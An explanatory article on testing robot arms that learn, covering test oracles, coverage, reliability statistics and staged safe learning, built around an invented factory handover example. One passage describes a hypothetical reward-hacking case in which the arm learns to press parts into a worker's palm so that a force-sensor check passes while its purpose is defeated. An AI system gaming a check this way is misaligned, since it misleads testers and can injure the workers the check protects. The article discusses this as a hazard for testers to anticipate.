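# Testing Safety-Critical Robots That Learn, and Running Their Learning Under Control During Development

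## What is a learning robot, and what does testing one involve?

A learning robot gets at least some of its behaviour from data or from trial and error, rather than from instructions a programmer wrote in advance. Testing a robot means running it in chosen situations and comparing what it does with what it should do. Learning complicates this comparison because the robot can change between tests, and sometimes during a test.

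In an invented example, a robot arm on a workbench in a pump factory picks a metal part from a tray, holds it out to a worker, and lets go once the worker has hold of it. It gets its information from a camera above the bench and a force sensor in its wrist. In its first week the arm often releases too late, so the worker has to tug, and it grips thin brackets hard enough to bend them. Both faults fade with practice. A tester needs to find out whether the arm's behavior has also changed in other ways, since it may, for example, now move faster toward the worker's hand.

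### How the arm learns

The arm's *policy* is the learned rule that turns what the robot senses into what it does. Many times a second, it takes in the camera image and the force reading and outputs a movement and a grip force. The policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. The *learning procedure* is the algorithm that changes those numbers in response to data, rewards or corrections. A tester can examine either the current policy or the learning procedure that keeps producing new ones, though people often confuse the two.

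In *imitation learning*, a person shows the robot what to do. An engineer steers the arm through a few hundred handovers, and the learning procedure adjusts the policy until its commands resemble the recorded ones. Such policies can fail when conditions differ from those in the demonstrations. In the opinion article *We know how to build smarter robots*, Kolhar (2026), a test engineer at the humanoid-robot company Figure AI, gives the examples of a different floor texture and an object at an unfamiliar angle.

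In *reinforcement learning*, the robot learns from a *reward*, a number that scores what just happened. The arm might gain a point for a completed handover and lose points for a dropped part or a long wait. The learning procedure tries variations and shifts the policy toward those that produce more reward over time, so the arm can learn a way of handing over parts that nobody showed it.

A *vision-language-action model* is a large neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. If one controlled the arm, the worker could say "the short bracket, please" and the arm would pick it out. Such a model is a kind of policy, not another way of learning. Developers typically train it on recordings from many tasks and then adjust it to their own task by imitation, reinforcement or both.

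A training run involves many random choices, which are fixed by a number called the *seed*, so the same procedure gives different policies with different seeds. Simula's *Unlocking the black box* describes how Jørn Eirik Betten, a doctoral researcher at the Norwegian institute, runs one learning algorithm under many seeds and maps the outcomes. Policies can succeed at the same task in different ways. For example, an arm trained with one seed might wait for the worker's hand, while an arm trained with another might push the part into it. Developers also save copies of the policy, called *checkpoints*, during training.

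### Frozen, retrained, or still learning

When a robot learns matters a great deal for testing. The simplest arrangement is a *frozen policy*, in which the developers train the arm, stop the learning procedure, test the resulting policy and ship it. Its parameters don't change after that. The arm may still act differently from day to day, because lighting and workers vary and some networks use a short memory of recent events to choose the next movement. But after a year in the factory, the policy would still be the same one the testers had.

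With *batch retraining*, the manufacturer collects recordings from arms in the field, runs the learning procedure on its own premises, and releases a new frozen policy every month or so. The policy doesn't change between releases, and testers can check each new version before any customer gets it.

*Learning in operation* removes that interval because the learning procedure keeps running after the robot enters service. By Friday the arm may have parameters that no tester has seen. According to a passage quoted in *The Future of Software Quality Assurance*, the structure that engineers originally designed then no longer determines the robot's behaviour, and the robot can depart from its design even without a fault.

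These cases are easy to confuse, partly because "learns from experience" fairly describes all of them. Kolhar's article ranks robots from remote control through imitation, learning from human corrections and self-supervised trial and error up to reinforcement learning. This ranking mixes how a robot learns with when it learns. It treats reinforcement learning as continuous interaction with the world, yet a developer can train the arm by reinforcement in a simulator, freeze the result, and ship a machine that never learns again. European machinery law uses the term "self-evolving behaviour" but, as the certification company Intertek (2025) points out, has no technical definition of it. The term might cover only machines that keep learning after deployment, or also those whose parameters changed only during training.

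### Safety-critical machines and safety functions

Engineers call a system safety-critical when its failure can injure people or do serious damage. Most software failures end in a crash or a wrong output, but a robot's failure can cause physical harm, as Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues note in *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a review of 247 papers on robot testing. Factories used to contain the danger with a fence, but the arm in the example could not do its job behind one. Industrial robots in general now work uncaged beside people, so fences no longer contain the danger, as Gotlieb (2019) points out in *Testing Robotic Systems*. Learning adds to the difficulty. *Safe AI* (2022) describes a tension between the flexibility of machines that learn from experience, which makes them harder to predict, and the need for them to behave safely.

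Some of the things the arm does matter more for safety than others. A *safety function* is a part of the machine whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. *The SISTEMA Cookbook 6* (Apfeld, Hauke and Otto, 2015), a guide from the German accident insurers' research institute, takes this definition from the machine-safety standard ISO 12100. It describes each safety function by the event that triggers it, the reaction, and the dangerous part of the machine. For example, when someone opens the front door of a lathe, a moving axis comes to a controlled stop within 800 milliseconds. For the arm, one safety function might be to stop all joints within a set time when the worker's head comes within a set distance. This function doesn't require learning, and developers can keep it out of the policy altogether.

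The border is less clear than this suggests, though. If the arm holds a heavy casting over the worker's feet, a weak grip immediately raises the risk, so the learned grip looks like a safety function under the ISO wording. The European Union's machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), defines the term somewhat more narrowly, requiring the function to serve a protective measure against a risk. Ordinary gripping arguably falls outside that definition unless the manufacturer relies on it for protection. Under either definition, the tester has to find out how much safety-relevant behaviour is in the part of the robot that changes.

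### Test cases, oracles and coverage

Engineers use *verification* to check whether a system meets its written requirements and *validation* to check whether it does what people need. A robot arm can pass verification by respecting every limit on speed and force, but fail validation because it hands parts over at an angle that hurts the worker's wrist.

Testing serves both purposes. In static testing engineers examine the software without running it; in dynamic testing they run it and watch for failures. A policy's parameters convey little to a human reader, so dynamic testing carries most of the weight for a learning robot. Its unit is the *test case*, a repeatable trial that Chur and colleagues, following the ISO software-testing standards, divide into four elements. For the arm they could look like this:

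- Precondition: the arm is at rest, a bracket lies in the tray, and a particular checkpoint is running.
- Test input: the worker reaches out half a second earlier than usual.
- Expected outcome: the arm slows down and releases only after the wrist sensor registers a pull.
- Postcondition: the worker has the bracket, the arm is back at rest, and the log shows no breach of the force limit.

Engineers can run such a case in a simulator or on the real machine. Of the papers that Chur and colleagues sorted by topic, 43 dealt with simulation and 13 with real-world tests. Simulation is cheaper and puts nobody at risk, but it reproduces friction, bending material and sensor noise imperfectly. The movements of a simulated worker are also only a guess at how a real person will move.

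A test also needs a *test oracle*, which decides whether the arm passed. The oracle might be a threshold, a program that compares results, or a person watching. It is easy to supply one for a calculator but harder for a handover, because many different motions would be fine and nobody can write down a single correct one. Testers can then use a partial oracle, which checks a property that every acceptable handover must have, such as not letting go before the worker has hold of the object. Simula's *Testing of Learning Robots (T-Largo)*, a plan for a project due to start in September 2018, describes learning algorithms as almost impossible to test accurately, and automatic test generation with partial oracles as the most promising approach.

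*Coverage* measures how much of the code, the model or the range of situations a set of tests has exercised. If the developers list 10 kinds of part, 12 hand positions and 3 levels of light, there are 360 combinations, and 90 tests with no repeats cover a quarter of them. The percentage depends on the list, which may omit situations such as a worker wearing reflective gloves. A high pass rate is also limited evidence of safety. Ding, Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *Embodied artificial intelligence*, observe that benchmarks typically report average success on a fixed set of tasks, while industrial users judge a robot by its worst case.

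### Controllability and observability

*Testability* is the degree to which a system supports testing. Garousi, Felderer and Kılıçaslan reviewed 208 papers for *A survey on software testability* (2018) and found that the factors mentioned most often were controllability and observability. *Controllability* is the tester's ability to bring about the state that needs testing, and *observability* is the ability to see what matters in the result. Both are matters of degree. The software engineer Robert Binder, whose definitions appear in TU Delft's *Controllability and Observability*, described them in terms of the work it takes to set up and run tests.

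Schrammel (2020), in *How Testable is Business Software?*, illustrates controllability with a program for products that expire after 30 days. A tester can't wait a month, so the programmer has to let the test supply its own clock. Even ordinary software often doesn't give tests this kind of control. Across 40 code repositories, Schrammel classed an average of 21% of lines as not testable in small units.

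A formula helps to show what learning does to each. *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query* (2025) describes a robot test as

s(t+1) = f(s(t), u(t); ω(t)).

Here s is everything observable about the robot and its surroundings at step t, and u is what the tester controls, such as where the worker's hand starts. The term ω collects disturbances, including any randomness in the robot's own algorithm. The robot's decisions have no term of their own. They sit inside f, the rule that leads from one state to the next. With a frozen policy f stays the same from run to run. For a robot that learns, one can bring the policy's parameters out into the open and call them θ:

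s(t+1) = f(s(t), u(t), θ(t); ω(t)),

where θ(t+1) depends on θ(t) and on what the robot has just experienced.

Controllability is reduced because the tester now has to set θ as well, and θ depends on the robot's past experience. To test the arm as it would be after 500 handovers to a left-handed worker, somebody has to supply the 500 handovers. The robot also learns from the tests themselves, so if a tester runs the same case ten times with learning switched on, the tenth run may involve a different policy from the first.

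Observability is a problem because a video of the handover doesn't show how the handover changed θ. Two successful handovers can look identical even though one of them changed the policy in a way that affects the robot's later behavior. Freedman (1991), in *Testability of Software Components*, described a symptom of this problem in ordinary programs, where a function returned red for the input 0 in the first test and green for the same input in the fifth. Freedman argued that when a repeated input gives a different output, the output depends on some state that the testers haven't identified.

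Programmers can deal with hidden state by turning it into an explicit input. Robot developers can do this more directly than most, by saving θ as a checkpoint and loading it before every run. This restores much of the controllability but less of the observability, because developers can see the millions of numbers in the file but can't readily interpret them. Freedman also warned that a program modified for testing may differ from the one that people deploy. The same applies to the arm. If it keeps learning after Monday, tests of Monday's checkpoint cover only the arm as it was on Monday.

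### Controlled learning

Developers can respond to all this by switching the learning off and testing what is left. They can also include the learning in the test. *Controlled learning* means deliberately running the learning procedure during testing and development, while developers set the conditions, limit the robot's actions, record the changes, and can stop and reverse the learning. Robotics has no settled name for this practice. The T-LARGO plan comes close to it. Simula's researchers wanted to control as well as test the learning of uncaged robot arms, and they called the question of how to do so wide open.

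Setting the conditions means choosing the parts, the lighting, the reward, the seed, and who or what stands opposite the arm, which could be a padded mechanical hand at first and a briefed volunteer later. If the developers change only one of these between two runs, that change is a reasonable explanation for any difference in what the arm learned. They cannot be certain, because the seed fixes only the computer's random choices, and friction and the volunteer's mood can still vary.

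The limits on the robot's actions have to be ones that the learning procedure cannot change. Speed and grip force have fixed maximums, and a *safety filter*, a separate mechanism, can override the policy when its next action could lead to a forbidden state. The record contains what the arm sensed and did, every reward and correction, and every change to the policy, with checkpoints. Kolhar recommends that developers also tag and review each human intervention as a possible sign of where the policy is weak.

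A test set-up needs one way to stop the arm and another to stop its learning. An emergency stop halts the arm but leaves the policy as the last update made it. Stopping the learning freezes the parameters, and the arm can go on handing out parts. To go back, developers load an earlier checkpoint along with the learning procedure's working data, such as its stored experience. Without that data, learning would resume along a different path. A volunteer who has practised with the arm for a week will still have the habits they formed, even after developers restore the checkpoint.

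Controlled learning uses much of the same machinery as ordinary training, but its purpose is to show developers how the learning goes rather than to produce a better policy, and they may discard the policy afterwards. They want to know whether the arm has learned to release a part because the worker pulls, or because pulls have usually come two seconds after it stops moving. They also want to know how the arm adapts when the factory switches to oily parts that slip, how long that takes, and what gets worse in the meantime. Finally, they study how cooperation changes, since the worker is learning too. Researchers call this mutual adjustment *co-adaptation*. For example, as the arm gets more punctual, the worker may stop looking before reaching out, and the two will then work together smoothly only while the arm is on time.

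## Why do ordinary tests say little about a robot that learns?

Running the learning procedure under control takes robots, volunteers and time, so a manufacturer may well ask why it can't test the arm the way it tests its other machines. In ordinary testing, engineers try a small sample of situations and draw a conclusion about the rest. Whether that conclusion is sound depends on what they can assume about the machine. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, list eight such assumptions:

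- Testers can say what range of behaviour is possible and which of it is acceptable.
- They can specify the inputs.
- The system connects to a fixed set of tools, platforms and services.
- Repeated trials are independent samples from one stable process.
- Test evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change.
- The objective stays the same from the design of the test through to its execution.
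- A component behaves inside the whole system as it did alone.
- A human operator can follow what the system is doing and has time to step in.

The list comes from work on software agents, but most of it would apply to any machine. A robot arm on a workbench has fixed connections, and its developers usually fix the reward too. Supervision depends on the worker as much as on the arm. Learning most directly undermines the other five assumptions, which concern behaviour, inputs, repetition, versions and components.

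### Saying in advance what is right

A lathe must stop within a set time after its door opens, and anyone with a timer can check that it does. Developers train a robot arm to hand over objects because they can't write a rule like that for a good handover.

Wagner, in *Implications of robot motion planning on testing and validation*, describes the same difficulty in software that recognises people. Nobody can fully define what makes a picture contain a person, so engineers train a neural network on a huge number of examples instead. Conventional safety engineering breaks an overall goal, such as not pinching anyone's hand, into requirements for smaller and smaller parts, each with its own tests. Engineers can't continue this breakdown inside a neural network, because they can't assign a requirement to some portion of its parameters. Wagner, who ran a company that tests autonomous systems,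 suggests treating the training data as a kind of requirement and checking how complete it is. For the arm, this would mean looking through the few hundred demonstrations for gaps, such as the absence of any left-handed worker.

The difficulty of supplying a test oracle, known as the oracle problem, affects all software to some extent. Chur and colleagues found that correct, acceptable and incorrect behaviour are hard to tell apart in robotics, and that researchers mostly get around this with models of the expected behaviour, scenarios or partial oracles. Another technique is *metamorphic testing*, in which the tester checks how the results of two tests relate without knowing the correct result of either. For example, if the worker stands ten centimetres further to the left, the arm should release the part about ten centimetres further to the left, wherever the best release point is.

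Such checks are useful, but they cover only what somebody thought to check. This is a bigger weakness with a robot that learns, because the learning procedure favours any behaviour that earns reward, including behaviour that satisfies the check but defeats its purpose. Suppose the arm loses points for letting go before the worker has hold of the part, and uses its wrist sensor to detect a hold. It could learn to press the part into the worker's palm until the sensor registers enough force. A tester who relied on the same sensor reading would pass all of these handovers.

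Hazard analysis has a similar problem. In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list the ways a part can fail, score each one for how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, and multiply the three scores. Kolhar, whose article gives personal views and not those of Figure AI, points out that a catastrophic failure scoring 10 × 1 × 1 gets the same total as a trivial one scoring 1 × 1 × 10. Experienced engineers use judgement to correct for this, but Kolhar thinks that is much harder to do reliably with a neural network, whose failures depend on context. For the arm, the occurrence score would be little more than a guess, because nobody can work out from the parameters how often the policy will mistake a gloved finger for a bracket, and the next update may change that rate.

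### Listing the inputs

No tester can try every input to ordinary software either, so testers divide the inputs into groups that the program should treat alike and try one from each group. This is called equivalence partitioning. They also try values on both sides of each boundary, which is called boundary value analysis. If a programmer has limited the grip force for parts under 200 grams, tests with parts of 199 and 201 grams are very informative.

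This works because a person chose the border and wrote it down. A learned policy's borders come from training, and they may follow things nobody considered, such as the shine on a bracket or the colour of a sleeve. The policy can then treat two brackets from the same group on the tester's list differently. Researchers have seen robots' benchmark scores collapse after small changes to a scene, as one would expect if the testers' groups don't match the policy's.

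Chur and colleagues found no robotics papers on boundary value analysis. They also found that developers often pick unusual cases from their own experience and that testing is often improvised. These findings come from publications, and companies may do more than they publish. Selecting the papers also involved a fair amount of judgement. Two of the reviewers independently screened the same 60 titles and agreed on half of them. For 160 abstracts, they agreed on 71 percent. The whole group then discussed the disagreements.

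If developers can't list the inputs, they can test the robot where it will work and observe how it behaves. Chur and colleagues counted 41 papers on such field tests. In *Testing Service Robots in the Field*, Ortega, Hochgeschwender and Berger give a detailed account of a ten-month test campaign for a mobile disinfection robot, whose ultraviolet lamps have to switch off when a person comes near. Two or three times a week, a developer tried to find ways to break the robot without using formal test cases. These sessions exposed defects caused by the variety of real surroundings, including unusual cases that the risk assessment could have missed. The team added the relevant cases to its formal tests, which ran full-time over a week.

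Field testing seems a sensible way to build up a list of situations the robot fails in, provided the robot doesn't change between tests. If the arm learns between sessions, it may handle a situation in April that it failed in March, while the April policy has weaknesses that nobody has found yet. Field tests are also slow. Chur and colleagues note that testers can run only a limited number a day and can hardly automate them.

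Kolhar believes that listing test cases fails completely for robots at the top of the article's five-level scale, which learn by reinforcement, because they can do too many different things. Kolhar proposes instead combining very large numbers of randomised simulations, adversarial tests and precise statements of what the policy must never do. The article does not report that this approach has succeeded, and it ends by asking readers what they have found to work in practice.

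Testers of a robot that learns lack a good reason to let one input stand for others. The number of possible inputs can't be the whole explanation, since ordinary software often has just as many. Randomised simulation doesn't automatically solve this problem. Kolhar recommends testing with the same techniques used for training, including domain randomisation, which randomly varies the look and physics of simulated scenes. If developers use the same generator for both, the tests will tend to leave out whatever the training left out. For example, if the generator never produces a reflective glove, a robot arm will be neither trained nor tested on one.

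### Repeating a test

When a test fails, an engineer normally reruns it to find the fault, repairs the fault and runs the test again. This depends on getting the same result from the same test, which is difficult even with robots that don't learn. According to Chur and colleagues, small differences in hardware can make two copies of the same robot behave differently, and even simulators can give different results on different computers. Wagner adds that many programs for planning a robot's movements choose among paths at random. Fixing the random numbers helps when engineers test the program alone, but in a complete robot a slight difference at the start can grow into a different movement.

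Wagner concludes that passing once shows little, and that testers should measure how often the robot passes and compare that rate with the one the safety argument relies on. This is reasonable for a frozen policy. If the arm completes 97 of 100 handovers, a statistician can say how far the true rate might plausibly be from 97 percent.

The calculation assumes a fixed failure rate, so it isn't valid while the robot is learning. Suppose the arm fails 10 of the first 50 handovers and none of the next 50. Its average failure rate is 10 percent, and the usual formula gives a margin of about 6 percentage points either way. But the rate began near 20 percent and ended much lower, so the average doesn't predict how the arm will perform tomorrow. The trend doesn't predict it either, because further learning can also make a policy worse. Loading the same checkpoint before each run makes the rate stable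 again, but only for that checkpoint.

### Testing the version that people will use

A manufacturer normally ships the product that passed its tests. Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014), in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, examined what happens to safety standards when the shipped product differs from the tested one. They looked at ISO TS 15066, then a draft, which gives guidance on industrial robots that share a workspace with people. Under the draft, experts first identify the task that the robot and the worker share, then look for hazards in that task and set limits, such as a maximum speed and a minimum distance between the two.

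To do all this before the robot enters service, the experts need the finished hardware, software, workplace and task, and they have to foresee every hazardous condition. Eder and colleagues argue that neither is possible when a worker can teach the robot a new task on the spot. The worker then chooses the task, and no expert has analysed it. They conclude that each newly learned task needs its own safety assurance, as does the learning process.

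The learning process is worth testing too, because a robot that learns by reinforcement finds out which actions are bad partly by trying them, and a worker may be standing next to it. Learning from a safe demonstration doesn't guarantee a safe result either. Eder and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot learned from a person how to swing a pendulum upright. The robot's hand moved quite differently from the person's because it had a different shape and grip. An assessment of the person's movement might therefore not hold for the robot's.

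This is a position paper without experiments, and the argument doesn't apply equally to every learning robot. If the manufacturer trains the arm and freezes the policy before calling in the experts, the experts have a finished system and a finished task to assess, and can proceed much as the draft describes. With monthly retraining, they would have to repeat the assessment for every release, which is expensive but possible. The argument is strongest for arms that the workers themselves teach and arms that keep learning in operation. For these, Eder and colleagues suggest doing part of the assurance during use, with monitors that check the robot's behaviour as it happens, an approach closely related to the safety filter.

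The problem extends beyond robots. Cummings (2023) writes in *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* that systems are usually tested during development and again in operation as they mature. Cummings considers this practice reasonable for deterministic systems but unsustainable for those with embedded AI. This is partly because developers keep changing the software, and a seemingly small change can have unexpected effects. Cummings wants routine tests after "meaningful software changes" but says the phrase still needs to be defined.

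It is hard to say when an arm that learns after every handover should be tested again. Each update changes the parameters only a little, and testing after every one would leave no time for handing over parts. But ten thousand small updates can add up to a very different policy. Which changes require a manufacturer to test again is partly a legal question.

### Testing the parts separately

Engineers usually test components alone, then in combination, and finally as a complete machine. The disinfection robot's team followed a similar sequence, testing how the robot detected people while it stood still, then while it moved, and later testing the whole disinfection routine. Ortega and colleagues report that adding interactions gradually helped the engineers cope with the complexity.

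Testing components separately is less informative when a robot has a learned policy, because the policy has adapted to the other components, including their faults. Suppose the arm's camera software places the worker's hand two centimetres too far to the left. During training, the policy learns to reach two centimetres to the right of the reported position, and the handovers go well. If an engineer then corrects the camera error, the software scores better on its own tests, but the arm starts to miss the worker's hand. With a vision-language-action model, there may be no separate components to test.

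Most published work on testing robots deals with the complete machine. Chur and colleagues found three papers on unit tests, which check the smallest pieces of a program, and seven on integration tests, which check how pieces work together. They warn that when a complete robot fails, engineers often can't tell whether the cause is in one component, in an interaction or in the overall design. With a learning robot, the cause may also be an event weeks earlier, such as an afternoon of handovers with a faulty force sensor.

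### Why coverage of code or neurons doesn't help much

Code coverage gives testers of ordinary programs some guidance. If a program contains the instruction "if the force exceeds 20 newtons, stop", it can either stop or continue at that point. If no test produces more than 20 newtons, testers can see from the coverage figure that one of these outcomes hasn't been tested.

A neural network's code has few branches. It puts every camera image through the same sequence of multiplications and additions, so a single handover can execute practically every line. The tester can therefore reach nearly 100 percent code coverage and still not know what the arm will do with an oily bracket. A safe policy and a dangerous one can share the same code and differ only in their parameters.

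*Neuron coverage* was an attempt to find a better measure. Pei, Cao, Yang and Jana proposed it in *DeepXplore* (2017). A neuron here is one of the network's small computing units, which takes in numbers and puts out another number. They counted a neuron as covered if at least one test input pushed its output above a chosen threshold:

neuron coverage = (neurons that exceed the threshold for at least one test input) / (all neurons).

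Pei and colleagues thought that a neuron no test had activated might represent behaviour nobody had seen yet. They searched for inputs that would activate new neurons and also make several networks trained for the same job disagree. The disagreement served as a test oracle, since at least one of the networks had to be wrong. They found thousands of errors this way, including cases in which a driving network would have steered a car into a guard rail.

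That doesn't show that the coverage part of the search found the errors. Harel-Canada and colleagues examined this in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They took existing methods for generating inputs that fool a network and added a term that rewarded higher neuron coverage. The test sets with higher coverage revealed fewer defects, contained less natural inputs, and pushed the network's answers towards particular categories. None of this work concerned robot arms, so the measure could still help there, but the 2020 results remove the main reason for expecting it to.

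The measure might fail because a network represents most things by many neurons acting together. A thousand neurons that can each be on or off have 2^1000 possible combinations, roughly a 1 followed by 301 zeros. A few well-chosen inputs might switch every neuron on at least once and leave almost all the combinations untried. When the robot learns, an update can also change what a neuron responds to, so a coverage figure measured before the update may not apply to the new policy. Roboticists have published little on tests that look inside the software. Chur and colleagues found two papers on tests derived from a program's internal structure and 47 on tests that treat the robot as a closed box.

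### How many hours without a failure?

A tester who can't reason from the inside of the policy can still let the arm work and count the failures. The most favourable case is a frozen policy, tested under realistic conditions, with trials that don't influence one another. Let p be the probability of a dangerous failure in one trial. The arm then gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below p, the tester needs enough trials that an arm with a rate of p would have had at most a 5 percent chance of passing them all:

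(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, about 2.996, rounded up. To show that the arm drops fewer than one part in 1,000, the tester needs about 3,000 handovers without a drop, which take a few days. The formula also works for hours. Showing that an arm has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours takes about three million hours without one, or some 340 years for a single arm working day and night. A hundred arms would need nearly three and a half years. If one dangerous failure occurs during the test, perhaps by bad luck, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours.

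In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli worked through this problem for systems such as aircraft controls. They classed one failure per million hours as only moderate reliability. In their example, a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, so testers with one copy could expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they could still expect to wait 114 years.

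Extrapolating from the way a program improves as programmers repair it does not make the required testing practical either. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 over six recorded stages of repair. On the fitted trend, programmers would have had to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the last fault alone would have taken about 340,000 years to appear.

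Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why successive repairs improve reliability less and less. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and programmers remove them, so the faults that remain rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of operation. One arm would probably never encounter such a fault, but a fleet of 5,000 arms would encounter it about once a year on average.

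Engineers still try to make such measurements. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the functional-safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, most strongly at its highest safety level, but acknowledges that demonstrating extreme reliability this way is very difficult. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case and may miss chances to reduce risk if they don't try, but accepts that doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case. Developers can sometimes set an easier reliability target for the policy by relying on a separate safety filter to protect people, so that a mistake by the policy doesn't lead directly to an injury.

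Simulation can shorten testing, but it measures the failure rate of a simulated arm with a simulated worker, and both are only approximations. Butler and Finelli showed that test times become manageable for a slow system that testers can run much faster than real time. A thousand simulated arms at ten times normal speed would complete three million hours in less than two weeks. But if the one dangerous failure in a million hours happens when a startled worker grabs at a slipping casting, it may never happen in the simulator.

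### What an update does to the count

Suppose the manufacturer has run its hundred arms for nearly three and a half years without a dangerous failure, and then retrains the policy to handle a new bracket. Those three million hours tested only the old policy. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the equivalent problem in ordinary software, where a programmer who repairs a fault may introduce a worse one. They say there is no limit to how much a bad repair can increase the failure rate, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the software for a long time without seeing a failure caused by it.

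A programmer who changes four lines can at least argue that the rest of the program doesn't depend on them. Retraining may alter millions of parameters at once, so nobody can identify a part that the change didn't affect. If every release restarts the count of test hours, frequent releases also limit how low a failure rate the manufacturer can demonstrate. A hundred arms accumulate about 73,000 hours in a month. With monthly releases, the best the manufacturer could claim for any one release, at 95 percent confidence, is fewer than one dangerous failure per 24,000 hours. It would need more than 4,000 arms to show fewer than one per million hours before the next release. If an arm learns continuously, its failure rate can change from day to day. Butler and Finelli remark in a footnote that testers would then have to estimate the rate separately for each point in time they care about, which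 takes even more testing.

Restarting from zero seems wasteful when the new policy is a slightly altered copy of one with an excellent record. Bayesian statistics offers a way to use that record. The tester starts with probabilities for how dangerous the new version might be, based partly on the old version's record, and revises them as the new version runs.

Say the old version's failure rate is known to be far below one per million hours. The developers think there is a 93 percent chance that the update left it there, and a 7 percent chance that it introduced a fault which causes a dangerous failure once in 10,000 hours on average. Averaged over both possibilities, the expected rate is about seven per million hours, which is too high. But each hour without a failure makes the bad possibility less likely. After about 20,000 such hours its probability falls to 1 percent, and the average reaches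 one per million. A hundred arms could do that in little more than a week. (This is a statement about an average, and so a different claim from the 95 percent confidence above.)

The saving is very large, and nearly all of it comes from the developers' assumptions. They assumed that the new version would work under the same conditions as the old one, that a bad update would produce a particular kind of fault, and, most importantly, that an update had a 7 percent chance of doing harm. If they had no idea how often updates do harm, the old version's record wouldn't help, however long it was.

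They could try to estimate that figure from earlier updates, treating the learning procedure as the thing under test and each update as one trial. If the same procedure had produced 40 updates under similar conditions and none had done harm, they could say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 7 percent of its updates do. But they would first have to establish that all 40 were harmless. For a fault that shows up once in 10,000 hours, this takes about 30,000 failure-free hours per update, or 1.2 million hours in all. The approach takes much less testing for harm that shows up within hours or days of learning, or that developers can recognise from the training record before the arm has hurt anyone. Either way, they have to let the arm learn many times, knowing that some of the updates may turn out badly.

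## How can a robot learn during testing without endangering people?

A robot that learns by reinforcement has to try bad actions to find out that they are bad. A robot arm that has never let go of a casting too early has no experience showing that an early release is worse than any other, so it will probably try one eventually. Developers want to see mistakes like this during controlled learning, but only when nobody is close enough for the casting to hit them.

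Testers can let the robot make mistakes where nobody will get hurt, or interrupt it in time. Early experimenters improvised their safety measures. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) mention a car that learned power slides on an empty test track, a small four-rotor helicopter (a quadrotor) that flew inside a safety net, and a larger helicopter with a trained pilot ready to take over. They found such measures mostly effective but hard to apply to other robots, and warned that handing control to a pilot often leads to accidents itself.

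### Four settings, with more at stake in each

A developer could let the arm learn in a simulator, then in a fenced cell, then beside a volunteer at reduced speed and force, and finally at working speed with a supervisor.

The arm can learn in a simulator, even if it drops ten thousand castings in the process. *On the use of simulation in robotics* (Choi, Crump et al., 2020), which grew out of a workshop of American researchers and government agencies, names three advantages for testing: developers can repeat a difficult case, they control the whole environment, and nobody gets hurt. Developers can also add simulated workers programmed to behave badly. But the paper lists uncertainty and human–robot interaction among simulators' weaknesses, and treats physical tests before deployment as mandatory.

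Testing in a fenced cell exposes the robot to real friction, delays and sensor noise. A padded mechanical hand or a second arm takes the worker's place, so the robot's mistakes can break a gripper but not injure a person.

A person first takes part when the robot is running at reduced speed and force. Slowing the arm from 1 m/s to 0.25 m/s cuts its kinetic energy to a sixteenth. Developers can start from the technical specification ISO/TS 15066, which limits how hard a robot may press on each part of the body. *A Systematic Review of Safety-Driven Approaches in Human–Robot Collaborative Systems* (Khan, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) gives example limits of 140 to 290 newtons. In the final setting, the robot runs at working speed, with oily parts and people in a hurry.

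The conditions for moving on might look like this for the arm (the numbers are invented):

| Setting | What it adds | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Many kinds of part and worker, at no risk | Five training runs with different seeds each end with 3,000 handovers within the force limit |
| Fenced cell | Real friction, delays and sensor noise | A frozen checkpoint completes 300 handovers within the limit, and so do the policies that result from further learning |
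| Bench with a volunteer, at reduced speed and force | A person who hesitates, pulls and changes their mind | Another 300 handovers within the limit, and an explanation for every time the safety filter stepped in |
| Bench at working speed, with a supervisor | Ordinary work | Learning stops, and the developers test the frozen policy |

The requirements in the table include several seeds and results after further learning because the robot keeps learning in each new setting, starting from the checkpoint that passed in the previous one. If the developers change the reward, the gripper or the learning procedure, testing should return to the simulator.

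If a frozen policy completes 300 handovers without exceeding the limit, testers can be 95 percent confident that it exceeds the limit less than 1 percent of the time. That assurance is much too weak to protect a volunteer. The test screens out policies with frequent faults, but the volunteer's safety depends on limits that the policy can't change.

### How far away does a person have to be?

One such limit is a minimum distance from people. Khan and colleagues list *speed and separation monitoring* among the protective methods in ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots. The robot keeps measuring its distance to the nearest person and brakes early enough to stop before they make contact.

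Suppose the arm moves toward the worker at 1 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s² and needs 0.1 seconds to react, while the worker walks toward it at 1.6 m/s. Braking takes 1/2 = 0.5 seconds, so the arm comes to rest after 0.6 seconds. Three distances add up:

- the worker walks 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96 m
- the arm travels 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m before it starts to brake
- the arm travels 1²/(2 × 2) = 0.25 m while braking

The total is 1.31 m. The developers then have to add margins for errors in the measured positions and for an outstretched hand that the camera doesn't detect immediately.

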